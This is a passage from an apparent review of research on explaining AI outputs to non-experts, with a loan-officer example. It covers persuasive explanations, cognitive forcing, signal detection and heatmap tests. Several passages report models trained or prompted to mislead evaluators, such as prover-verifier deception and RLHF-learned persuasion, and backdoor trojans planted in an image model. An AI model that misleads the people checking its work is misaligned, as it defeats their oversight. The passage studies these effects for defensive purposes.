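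Language models can also make wrong answers more convincing when prompted to. In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024), Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues had three models write arguments for the second-best answers to 500 common-sense questions. People rated how convincing each answer was, from 1 to 5, before and after reading the argument. GPT-4's arguments raised the average rating from 2.96 to 3.53, while Claude's and GPT-3.5's raised it by 0.1 or less. An automated analysis found selective evidence in 79% of GPT-4's arguments, which isn't surprising because the researchers had instructed the models to make a strong case and not to acknowledge that other answers were possible.

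The ratings also don't measure how often anyone would have made a mistake. Some second-best answers are quite reasonable. For example, "trouble" counts as the wrong answer to a question about what the government sometimes has too much of.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) measured the decisions of 320 participants, who predicted either whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain income. All of them saw GPT-4o's prediction. A quarter received no explanation, and the rest read one that was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive.

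The researchers had predicted that more persuasive explanations would make people less accurate, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with AI-only support, but extremely persuasive explanations didn't increase reliance further and may have put people off. An exploratory analysis suggested that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions, which would explain why following a fairly accurate AI more often didn't make people more accurate.

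Together with Si and colleagues' results, this suggests the lender should worry about ordinary, reasonable-sounding text as well as salesmanship. The lender also can't rely on officers to say when an explanation has misled them. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people who missed errors in a model's reasoning still often reported high trust in it.

### Formats that make checking easier

Extra structure can please readers without helping them check. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people GPT-5's reasoning in six formats, after planting a single error in some of the texts. Three of the formats give the clearest picture:

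| Format | Chosen as favourite | Planted errors located | Errors reported in correct texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| A plan, then the steps | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |

Participants were much worse at finding errors with the most popular format, a plan followed by steps, than with plain steps. But that format led by only two people, and each error-finding percentage comes from fewer than 50 judgments. Participants also saw the same problem in all six formats, so a correct version could have revealed the error in another. The lender could reasonably start with plain steps, but would need to test them on officers who see each file once.

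Explanations can also state the model's uncertainty. Steyvers and colleagues found that when an explanation's wording matched the model's confidence, sounding unsure if the model gave its answer a low probability, readers could better tell right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates of whether an answer was right also came closer to the model's probabilities. This works only if the probabilities are informative, and ChatGPT-5's often weren't on Cohen and colleagues' logic questions.

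Citations should help more directly, because they lead the reader to evidence outside the explanation. Si and colleagues gave one group ChatGPT's explanations with citations, alongside the cited Wikipedia passages. People relied less on wrong explanations when the passages were included, but they were no more accurate overall than people who had only the passages. A sentence such as "The bank admits the mix-up (page 14)" could even do harm if our officer accepts it without checking the page.

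The model can also generate reasons for and against its answer. Si and colleagues found that this reduced over-reliance too, but people were again no more accurate than with the passages alone. One of the two arguments has to defend a false conclusion, and that argument can be very poor. For example, ChatGPT's argument against the true claim that Neptune has more than 13 moons was that Neptune has 14, which supports the claim.

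Palod and colleagues tested the same idea on their exam problems, which participants could rarely solve themselves. Each of the five groups had 25 people, who judged four right answers and four wrong ones.

| What participants saw with the question | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| A justification | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
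| A summary of the reasoning text | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| The reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Reasons for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

The last column shows how well each group told right answers from wrong ones. People who read the reasoning text accepted about as many wrong answers as those who saw only the answer, and many more right ones. Palod and colleagues' own figures therefore don't support their conclusions that only reasons for and against really helped people tell the two apart, and that reasoning text made people trust answers whether or not they were right.

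The group given reasons for and against accepted the fewest wrong answers, the measure that matters most to a lender trying to catch wrong refusals. But the gap between that group and the group given only the answer is about seven answers in a hundred, and groups this small could differ by that much by chance.

### Training models to be checkable

Besides changing what the reader sees, as these methods do, developers can train the model to write text that is easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on school mathematics problems together with a smaller, weaker model that checked its solutions. They sometimes rewarded the larger model for correct solutions that the checker accepted, and sometimes for wrong solutions that fooled it. The wrong solutions gave the checker practice at spotting deception.

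As training went on, people working under time pressure got better at judging solutions from the helpful role and worse at judging those from the deceptive role. The method therefore also produced a model that was good at misleading people, so its success depends on developers releasing only the helpful version. School mathematics suits this kind of training because each problem has a known answer. But the lender won't know for years whether an applicant it approves will repay her loan, and it never finds out whether those it refuses would have repaid theirs.

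In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method that instead rewards a model for answers people rate highly. Evaluators had three to ten minutes to decide whether each answer was correct. The training made the models no better at the tasks, but evaluators accepted their wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on questions about long passages and 18 points on programming tasks.

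Marusich and colleagues later found that more persuasive wording did not make people rely on the AI more, so a convincing tone alone probably doesn't explain Wen and colleagues' result. But Marusich and colleagues only instructed GPT-4o to be persuasive, while Wen and colleagues' models had learned from feedback which wrong answers people accept. Training on feedback can find weaknesses in readers that nobody thought to describe in an instruction.

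Newer training methods are designed to make explanations faithful as well as easy to check. Liu and colleagues trained models to rely more on the steps that logically support each conclusion. This improved the properties they targeted without reducing the accuracy of the answers.

If the lender tunes its model on officers' ratings, it might reproduce Wen and colleagues' result on a small scale, because officers may rate a sensible-sounding reason highly even when the refusal is wrong. If it tunes the model at all, it should use files where it already knows which refusals were wrong, and reward explanations that lead officers to overturn those refusals and confirm the correct ones.

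## Design the interface so that non-experts notice errors

Besides the explanation, the lender decides what else goes on the officer's screen, what appears first, and whether the officer has to do anything before confirming a refusal. Those choices affect how many mistakes the officer catches, even if the software and its answers stay the same.

### One price, four screens

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 online participants used a model to help estimate the selling prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side. Participants saw eight facts about each apartment, such as the number of bedrooms and the distance from the subway. For some people the model used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, while for others it used all eight facts. The screen either displayed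 the model's weights or hid them. With one exception, everyone saw the same predicted price for each apartment, so differences in behaviour had to come from the presentation.

In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments and learned what each had sold for. For each of 12 more, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate. The last two apartments were unusual. One, which the researchers had invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it far too high because it adds $350,000 for every bathroom. The other was a real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms.

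People who could see the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions, but understanding a model wasn't enough to catch its mistakes. For the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see a model's weights stayed closer to its inflated price than people who couldn't. On ordinary apartments, most people would have made better estimates by copying the model, yet those who saw the two-feature model's weights followed it no more closely than those who had the eight-feature model with its weights hidden.

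For the real two-bathroom apartment, people with any version of the model made worse estimates than a comparison group without one, and seeing the model's weights made the estimates even worse.

| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Effect of visible weights on correcting the three-bathroom price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | People corrected it less |
| 2 | 750 | Prices one-tenth as high, close to the US median | People corrected it less |
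| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they heard about the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | No guessing of the model's predictions; half saw a message about unusual apartments | People corrected it less without the message; no significant difference with it |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons. The extra numbers may have distracted people from the odd layout. People who knew the weights could also guess the model's inflated price fairly accurately, and that guess was still on the screen when they gave their own estimate. People who couldn't see the weights seem to have assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so the guess on their screen was lower.

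The fourth experiment removed the guessing, and visible weights still did harm, so the guesses can't be the whole explanation. A red message said that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked people to take this into account. Those who saw it corrected the price more, whether or not they could see the weights. This fits the idea that people were distracted, but pointing out the problem would probably help them whatever the reason they had missed it.

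In the third experiment, estimating the prices first may also have made people look more closely at the apartments. But everyone in that experiment did this, and the screen showed their own earlier estimate instead of a guess at the model's prediction, so we can't tell which change mattered.

The officer's table of points could cause the same problem by drawing his attention to the arithmetic and away from the file. The researchers suggest hiding a model's workings until the user asks for them. The lender could show the entries and page numbers first, and show the points only when the officer clicks a button.

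### Better judgement or more suspicion

In these experiments, a low estimate for an unusual apartment counted as a correction, so someone who distrusted every price would have seemed just as good at noticing errors. To tell good judgement from general distrust, we also need to know how people respond when the model is right.

Signal detection theory, which researchers developed for tasks such as reading radar screens, provides a way to do this. The hit rate is the share of wrong answers that a person questions, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right answers that she questions. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", combines them:

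d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a standard bell curve. It gives 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. Someone who questions the same share of right answers as wrong ones has a d′ of 0, however large that share is.

Suppose the lender tests two screens and gets these results:

| | Screen A | Screen B |
|---|---|---|
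| Wrong refusals questioned (hits) | 60% | 80% |
| Right refusals questioned (false alarms) | 20% | 40% |
| z(hit rate) | 0.25 | 0.84 |
| z(false-alarm rate) | −0.84 | −0.25 |
| d′ | about 1.10 | about 1.10 |

A manager who looked only at hits would buy screen B, even though it makes the officer more likely to question any refusal and no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. In signal detection theory, each refusal gives him some degree of suspicion, which is higher on average for wrong refusals, and he questions a refusal when his suspicion passes a threshold. Screen B lowers that threshold but doesn't change d′, which measures how far apart the average suspicion is for right and wrong refusals.

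Making the officer more suspicious can still be worthwhile. Of the 1,200 refusals he reviews in twenty mornings, 60 are wrong. With screen A he questions 36 of the wrong refusals and 228 of the correct ones. With screen B he questions 48 wrong refusals and 456 correct ones. Screen B therefore helps the lender catch 12 more mistakes but adds 228 unnecessary checks, which take 19 hours at five minutes each.

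The lender wanted officers to catch 90% of wrong refusals while flagging no more than 2% of right ones, which requires a d′ of about 3.3. An officer with a d′ of 1.1 who kept his false alarms to 2% would catch only 17% of the wrong refusals. Telling him to flag more refusals, or fewer, can't close that gap, so the screen needs to give him better evidence.

The calculation assumes that suspicion varies equally for right and wrong refusals, which may not be true. It also fails for scores of 0% and 100%, where z is infinite, so researchers have to adjust them. These scores are common in small tests, because someone who sees only three wrong answers can score only 0, 33, 67 or 100%. Researchers should report both rates as well as d′.

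### Warnings about unusual inputs

The red message in the apartment experiment appeared only when the model had made a bad prediction, so participants never saw a false warning. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to detect unusual cases, but its warnings would sometimes be wrong.

Suppose an applicant earns 40 thousand and has missed one payment, which gives her a score of 52. A clerk leaves off a zero and enters 4 thousand, so her score falls to 34. A warning that her income is unusually low would prompt the officer to check her payslips. But some applicants do earn 4 thousand. If the warning appears on half of the 60 wrong refusals and a tenth of the 1,140 right ones, the officer sees 144 warnings, of which 30 point to a mistake, and after a few days he may stop reading them.

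The warning would also fail to appear for the bank's mix-up, because two missed payments are not unusual. The officer might then assume the file is fine because no warning appeared, as prescribers did when their software failed to alert them to a mistake. The lender should test the warning on files with ordinary-looking errors as well as strange ones.

### Make people think before they accept

Other designs use cognitive forcing, which adds a step to interrupt quick acceptance and make people think about the case. Doctors do this with checklists, or by pausing before they settle on a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI explanations in *To Trust or to Think*. They argued that people rarely examine each explanation and instead form a general impression of whether the AI is any good.

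In one study, 199 people looked at photographs of meals. They had to choose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with a similar-tasting one that contained fewer. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the photographs. In the rest, it failed to recognise that ingredient, so anyone who compared its list of ingredients with the picture could find the mistake.

Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, and some of these were also shown the AI's confidence when it was unsure. Others used one of three forcing designs, which made them click a button to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or choose an answer first and then decide whether to change it. Another group had no AI.

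| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choices, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right choices when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Wrong suggestions followed | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of right choices when the AI was wrong, but people without any AI still did far better on those meals. Overall accuracy barely changed, which implies that people with forcing made slightly fewer right choices when the AI was right, about 67% instead of 72%. If we count every departure from a right suggestion as a false alarm, d′ was about 0.2 with immediate explanations and 0.5 with forcing. These rough figures, calculated from rounded averages, suggest that forcing made people slightly better at telling wrong suggestions from right ones, as well as more suspicious overall.

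The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer deciding first over a delay or a button. Stating confidence made no significant difference either.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. They also trusted these designs less and wanted to use them less, though these differences were not significant. But when the AI was wrong, participants tended to do better with systems they liked and trusted less. A lender that let its officers vote for a screen might therefore end up with the one on which they miss the most errors.

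Buçinca and colleagues also divided participants by need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. They concluded that forcing mainly helped people who enjoy it, and warned that it could widen the gap between the two groups. The figures only partly support this. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share who chose the right ingredient from 8% to 29% in the high group and from 9% to 26% in the low group. The benefit was clearly unequal only for the complete answer, including the best replacement, where the high group rose from 2% to 11% and the low group from 3% to 6%. The high group also liked and trusted the forcing designs less.

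Cognitive forcing doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites a 373-person experiment on psychiatric violence-risk decisions in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations. The designs did especially badly with people low in need for cognition. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) reports that participants, who had to read a conversation and a document and then write a correct reply, found it too much effort to write their own version before seeing the AI's. The paper recommends using forcing only when the AI is not highly confident. That would save effort, but it would leave people unprotected against mistakes the AI makes with high confidence.

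For our officer, a 30-second wait would take half an hour out of a morning of sixty files. If he were asked to decide first, he would already know the software's answer, because he reviews only refusals. The lender could instead ask him to count the missed payments in the credit report and enter the number before the screen shows the software's figure. This takes less time than making the whole decision, and it directs him to the entry he has to check. He would still need to read the bank's letter to learn that the payments aren't the applicant's.

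### Answer the mistake the person is likely to make

An interface can also respond to the user's probable reasoning. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) started from Miller's finding that explanations are contrastive. Most software lists the reasons for its own answer, but their system predicts what the user would have chosen and explains why the AI's choice is better.

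The study's 628 participants read about fictitious people and picked the best of seven exercises for each person. To produce the explanations, the researchers trained one model on an exercise expert's choices and another on the public's choices, which predicted what a layperson would probably pick. Software then worked out how that exercise differed from the AI's choice in intensity, goals and preferences, and GPT-4 turned the differences into sentences. For someone who wants to lose weight, the explanation might be that running is a cardio exercise and pilates isn't.

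Each participant answered five questions alone, 14 with the support under test, and five more alone. The AI was right on ten of the 14. Participants' scores on the last five questions, adjusted for their scores on the first five, measured what they had learned.

| Support | Right answers on the last five questions | Wrong AI suggestions followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | – |
| Reasons for the AI's choice only | 39% | 58% |
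| Contrast with a likely human choice | 47% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random choice | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the person's own choice, after she had made it | 43% | 59% |

People learned significantly more when the AI contrasted its choice with the one a person would likely make than when it gave only its reasons, but they were no better at noticing its mistakes. When the AI was wrong, people with AI support chose the right exercise 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people without it.

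The experiment's design may explain this. Whenever the AI's answer was wrong, the exercise it was contrasted with was wrong too, and usually worse. The explanation therefore compared two bad answers and gave reasons to prefer the AI's. Letting people decide first didn't help either, perhaps because the explanation then gave reasons against the choice they had made. Contrasting the AI's answer with a better one might give a different result, but the designer would need to know when the AI was likely to be wrong.

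The researchers think contrastive explanations are most useful when there are many possible answers. A loan decision has only two, but the officer can still make a predictable mistake, such as adding back only the 8 points from the attribution chart. The screen could display, "Removing both payments adds 16 points, which brings the score to 55." He can't learn from this message that the payments belong to somebody else, but once he knows that, it prevents him from confirming the refusal anyway.

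Another option is a partial explanation, which shows some of the AI's solution and leaves the rest to the user. According to *AI Watchdog*, an earlier experiment found that partial solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but complete solutions reduced it more. Having users solve part of the problem may help less than giving them all the steps to check.

Choosing any of these designs without testing it would be unwise. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people accepted right advice and rejected wrong advice. It found positive effects of the designs in seven studies, negative effects in five, and no clear effect in six. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, so these mixed results apply to non-experts.

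### Faults that nobody has described

Unlike the officer, a developer who receives a finished model may not know what sort of error to look for. In the wolf and husky experiment, most students noticed the snow once LIME highlighted it, but snow is easy to see and obviously shouldn't affect the classification.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied harder cases by training image models to rely on irrelevant cues, such as a hospital's tag on X-rays of children's hands, a striped pattern, or a blurred background. They then compared explanations of these models with those of sound models.

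Heatmaps for the faulty model usually highlighted the tag when an X-ray contained it, but they were much less reliable for the blur. A developer who doesn't know about the tag may also look only at X-rays without one, where the heatmap has no tag to highlight. For three of the four heatmap methods, the faulty model's maps of such images looked rather different from the sound model's, but a developer with only one model can't make that comparison.

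The maps also highlighted the tag to some extent even when the model didn't use it, so a bright patch over a tag doesn't prove that the model relies on it.

The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a model that identifies dog breeds. They warned some of them about possible irrelevant cues. Besides heatmaps, they also tested two other types of explanation. One showed the training images that had most influenced a prediction. The other, TCAV, scored how much the model relied on named concepts, which someone has to choose in advance. The table gives the median rating in each group, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

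| What people saw | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the faulty model. Without a warning, heatmaps and concept scores lowered its rating from 4 to 3, which isn't low enough to stop people from using it. People shown influential training images rated both models 3, as we would expect if the images made them more doubtful without helping them tell which model was faulty.

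*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some of these methods may detect unknown cues after all. It proposes a way to measure how much a faulty model's explanations differ from a sound model's, whatever the type of explanation. People can only notice a difference if there is one, but the measure uses both models, so it doesn't show whether someone with only the faulty one would see that something was wrong.

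In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 faults, called trojans, in a model that labels photographs. A smiley-face sticker made it answer "bullfrog", and a fork anywhere in the picture could make it answer "cicada". To plant the sticker trojan, the researchers altered only one training image in 3,000. The model's accuracy on normal photographs fell by only 2.9 percentage points after they planted all 12, so an ordinary accuracy test might not have alerted anyone.

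They first tried 16 heatmap methods on images that contained a planted sticker or other patch. Most struggled to locate the patch better than a simple edge detector. They then tested methods that need no such images. These start from the suspicious answer, such as "cicada", and generate pictures that push the model towards that answer. If the pictures look like forks, the user has found the trigger.

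About 1,000 people looked at pictures like these and chose the trigger from eight options. The most helpful of the seven existing methods alters an image generator's output until it fools the model. Casper and colleagues conclude that these methods do more than heatmaps, despite having less information, but leave much room for improvement. The task was also easier than real debugging, where a developer has no list of options that includes the right answer and doesn't know in advance that "cicada" is the label to investigate.

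Software now lets people without programming skills train their own models, so novices may have to find the errors in them. In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) added three kinds of explanation to DashAI, one such program, and tested them with ten novices and ten experts. At least 80% of participants completed each task, such as producing and interpreting a chart of feature attributions. Novices tended to rate the explanations more highly than experts did, and experts wanted more detail.

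These results show that people could operate the screen and liked it. The tasks didn't include finding a fault in a model, so we don't know whether the novices would have noticed one. The researchers also write that explanations improved people's confidence and their sense that the system was predictable, but every participant received explanations, so the study had no comparison group.

The lender's officers have similar trouble noticing skewed training data. Suppose a factory closed in one town, many people there fell behind on their loans, and the lender trained a new model on records from that year. An officer who sees one file at a time can't discover that the model learned from an unusual year. The lender could give officers a table of past borrowers and defaults by town and year. To test whether they can spot the skew from the table, the lender would show some officers a table with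 the skew and others a table without it, then count how many in each group object.

### Screens for reviewing an agent

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task in several steps using tools such as search and e-mail. The person in charge may have to approve a plan, individual actions, or both.

These screens could use cognitive forcing, which adds a step to make people engage with the AI's output. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) applies it to an AI's plans for writing tasks. It cautions that the step must take enough effort to make people engage, but too much can tire them, worsen their performance and reduce their trust. The screens could also break the work into parts. *AI Watchdog* cites research in which an AI divided a data analysis into smaller goals and listed its assumptions, and users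 could edit both. This design made users better at checking and steering the AI's output.

The lender could use an agent to prepare the files. Its plan might be to fetch the applicant's credit report, compare the missed payments with any letters from the bank, recalculate the score and send the decision. The officer approves the plan because every step is sensible. The agent then fetches the report of another customer with the same name. The officer couldn't have caught this mistake by reading the plan, because the agent hadn't made it yet.

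Before the letter goes out, the reviewer needs another screen that shows the name, date of birth and address from the credit report next to those on the application. He can compare them in a few seconds. If he had to approve all four steps in sixty files, he would click 240 times in a morning and probably stop looking. It makes more sense to ask for his approval only at the last step, because he can't undo it.

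The lender can plant errors in test files to find out what he misses. In some files, the plan would leave out the comparison with the bank's letters. In others, the plan would be complete, but the agent would fetch the wrong report. The lender should calculate a separate hit rate for each kind of error, because an overall hit rate of 50% could mean that he catches every incomplete plan and none of the wrong reports. He should also count false alarms on files without errors.

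## Test whether people understand the system

An officer who misses a planted error may have been careless, or he may not know how the software calculates its scores. The lender needs a test that distinguishes the two, because the first problem requires a better screen or fewer files per morning and the second requires a better explanation.

Baer and colleagues adopt an account in which understanding consists of abilities that people can demonstrate. Predicting what a system will do is one such ability, but someone who has it may lack others. The lender could test four of them with questions like these:

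| Ability | Question for the officer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | An applicant earns 44 thousand and has missed one payment. Will the software approve her? | Yes, with 54 points |
| Predict how the output changes with the input | What if she had missed two? | No, she would have 46 |
| State the rule | How does the software weigh missed payments against income? | One missed payment cancels out 16 thousand of income |
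| Spot when the rule fails | Which of these three refusals is wrong? | The one whose file contains the bank's letter |

An officer who has seen hundreds of files might predict refusals well without being able to explain how. Another might recite the formula without realising that the bank's letter matters.

### How to run a forward simulation test

A forward simulation test usually starts with training. In a common version, the participant sees a case with its explanation, predicts the output, and then sees the system's actual output. After perhaps 20 of these trials, she predicts the outputs for 20 new cases without feedback.

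Her score means little until we compare it with guessing. Someone who guesses on 20 questions with two possible answers has about a 2% chance of getting 15 or more right, because 21,700 of the 1,048,576 equally likely patterns of right and wrong answers have at least 15 right.

| Right answers out of 20 | Chance that a guesser does at least this well |
|---|---|
| 13 | 13.2% |
| 14 | 5.8% |
| 15 | 2.1% |
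| 16 | 0.6% |

If the lender sets the pass mark at 15, about one guesser in 50 will pass. But many people who have learned something will fail, since someone who can predict 70% of the outputs has only a 42% chance of reaching 15. More trials would reduce both errors, as long as the participants don't get tired.

The test also needs as many approvals as refusals, so that nobody can pass by answering "refused" every time.

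An explanation can also reveal the system's answer. Suppose the officer sees an attribution of −3 for income and −8 for missed payments, and knows that the average applicant scores 50. He can subtract 11 and predict a refusal without learning anything about how the formula treats other applicants. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) therefore explains one set of cases and tests people on another. It also measures how well people predict after seeing the same training examples without explanations, because people can learn something from the examples alone.

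They also make people answer every question, since an explanation method that covers only a few cases would otherwise look better than it is. And they include as many wrong outputs as right ones, because if the software is nearly always right, a participant can predict its output by working out the correct decision herself, without understanding the software. For example, when the bank's letter shows that the missed payments aren't the applicant's, someone who understands the software will predict a refusal, even though the applicant deserves the loan.

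Researchers could save money by having a language model take the test instead of a person, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that the model can answer without using the explanations. Researchers who try this should at least check whether the model does just as well without the explanations.

### How faithful a heatmap has to be

Baer and colleagues used forward simulation to test how much faithfulness matters to readers. They generated random curves and added either a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) to a short stretch of each. The random movements were about as large as the added feature, so people couldn't easily tell which bump determined the class. A heatmap marked the stretch on which a simulated AI had based its answer, but readers still had to look at the curve to see whether it rose or fell there.

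The researchers divided the 200 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, into four groups. One group always saw the heatmap in the right place. For the others, they slid it sideways so that it covered only 85, 70 or 55% of the feature. Everyone did 20 training trials with feedback and 20 test trials without it, and then described the pattern they thought the AI used.

| Correctness of the heatmap | Participants | Average accuracy on the test | Participants who named the true rule |
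|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | .690 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | .625 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | .544 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | .525 | 2 |

People did clearly worse with heatmaps that were 70 or 55% correct than with fully correct ones. The researchers found no further drop between 70 and 55%, and could rule out a drop of 10 points or more. The comparison between 85 and 100% was inconclusive, because the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 15-point drop to a 2-point gain.

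The 51 people with fully correct heatmaps were split in a way the averages don't show. Twenty-three got at least 16 of the 20 trials right, while many of the others stayed near chance. Nobody in the 70% and 55% groups scored above 15, roughly what we would expect if most of them were guessing. Less faithful heatmaps seem to have reduced the number of people who caught on, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

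Even successful participants often couldn't state the rule. Of the 23 who reached .8 with fully correct heatmaps, 12 named the peaks and valleys, nine described something else, and two reported no pattern. Some may have learned to match shapes to classes without putting the rule into words, and the researchers may have misjudged some short answers. But a company that used only a prediction test would have concluded that all 23 understood the AI.

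The result doesn't fully support either side of the dispute over faithfulness as a standard. Faithfulness mattered, since hardly anyone learned the rule from a badly placed heatmap. But a developer who improved a method from 55% to 70% would have a better score to publish without detectably helping readers, and more than half the readers were still below .8 when the score was perfect.

These percentages shouldn't become a standard for real explanations. Baer and colleagues measured how much the heatmap overlapped a feature they had planted. With a real model, nobody knows the right answer in advance, so developers usually remove the top-ranked inputs instead. A score of 85% on that test may mean something different.

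The curves were also deliberately meaningless, so participants had no prior knowledge to draw on. When a heatmap highlights the wrong line of a credit report, a loan officer's knowledge of credit can help him recover from the error, or it may lead him to a sensible reason that the model never used. The simulated AI was never wrong, so the experiment couldn't test whether people notice when its rule fails. Because everyone received a heatmap, we can't tell whether the poor ones made people's understanding worse or just didn't help.

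### Which explanations help people predict

Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation on 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000. The students predicted the models' outputs before and after they saw explanations, and gave 2,166 responses in all.

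Some of the tests used a version of counterfactual simulation in which the students predicted the model's output for an edited input. For example, the model called "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" positive, and students predicted whether it would still do so after "sucks" became "bothers" and a few other words changed. The model still called the edited review positive. LIME's explanation showed that "funny" and "moment" had pushed the original output towards positive, and both words were still there after the edit. Half of the responses were right before people saw explanations, compared with five out of six from people who then saw either LIME or the most similar known review.

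Another review began "A bittersweet film", and the edited version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary". One method had explained the model's original output with the single word "bittersweet". From this, people could learn that the word was enough to make the model answer "positive", but not what the model would answer without it. None of the explanations helped on this example.

Only two results were statistically significant. LIME raised accuracy on the income records by 11 points, and explanations based on similar cases raised it by 10 points in counterfactual simulation. The true gains could be from 1 or 2 points to about 20. Hase and Bansal made 20 comparisons of this kind, so we would expect about one to look significant even if none of the explanations worked. The students also answered the same questions twice, and there was no comparison group that answered them twice without explanations,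 so practice may have added to the gains.

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), Colin, Fel and colleagues avoided the practice problem by assigning different people to each condition. They recruited 1,150 people online and analysed the answers of the 723 who passed their checks. Participants studied five images with the model's answers, predicted its answers for seven new ones, and repeated this twice. Most also saw heatmaps while they studied, but nobody saw one during the test.

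One group received a placebo, a map that highlighted the eye-catching parts of the picture without using any information about the model. This shows whether any coloured overlay helps, perhaps by making people pay attention. The percentages below are averages of the three rounds.

| What the model had to tell apart | No heatmap | Placebo heatmap | Best of six heatmap methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 62% | 59% | 82% |
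| Two families of leaves | 75% | 77% | 85% |
| Kit foxes and red foxes | 60% | 56% | 60% |

The model in the husky task relied on the background, as in the LIME experiment with snow. This time the experiment had a comparison group, so we can be more confident that heatmaps help people discover this kind of cue. Heatmaps also helped with the leaves, which most people can't tell apart. None of the six methods helped with the foxes.

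Colin and colleagues think this is because a heatmap shows where to look but not what to look for. If the map highlights a fox's ears, the viewer still doesn't know whether the model responds to their size, shape or colour. The lender would have the same trouble with an attribution that gave −8 to "payment history" without showing whether the model responded to how many payments were missed or how recently. The researchers found that heatmaps helped less when the highlighted parts of the two classes looked alike. This fits their explanation, but the three tasks differ in many other ways.

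They also measured faithfulness by removing the top-ranked pixels, but the scores didn't predict which methods would help people. In the two tasks where heatmaps helped, some of the least useful methods had the best scores. The methods' maps also look different, so we can't conclude that faithfulness caused this. Baer and colleagues' experiment is better evidence because it changed only the heatmap's position.

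No method was best on every task. Grad-CAM helped most with the huskies but gave no significant benefit on the leaves. A developer therefore can't assume that a heatmap method that ranks well in a published comparison will suit her task. Even if people learn to predict her model, they won't necessarily make better decisions with it, so she needs to test their decisions separately.

### Reading a rule and applying it

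If the lender prints its formula, nobody has to infer the rule from examples. Engineers who specify what robots may do have often assumed that stating a rule explicitly guarantees that people will understand it. They write the requirements in temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "the robot always stays out of this area" or "it reaches the flag within 20 seconds".

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers that called such specifications interpretable, none of which had tested the claim on people other than the authors. So they asked 62 people to check specifications for a game of capture the flag on a grid. Each specification constrained the blue team's moves, and participants had to say whether every plan that obeyed it would win, some permitted plans would lose, or no plan could satisfy it.

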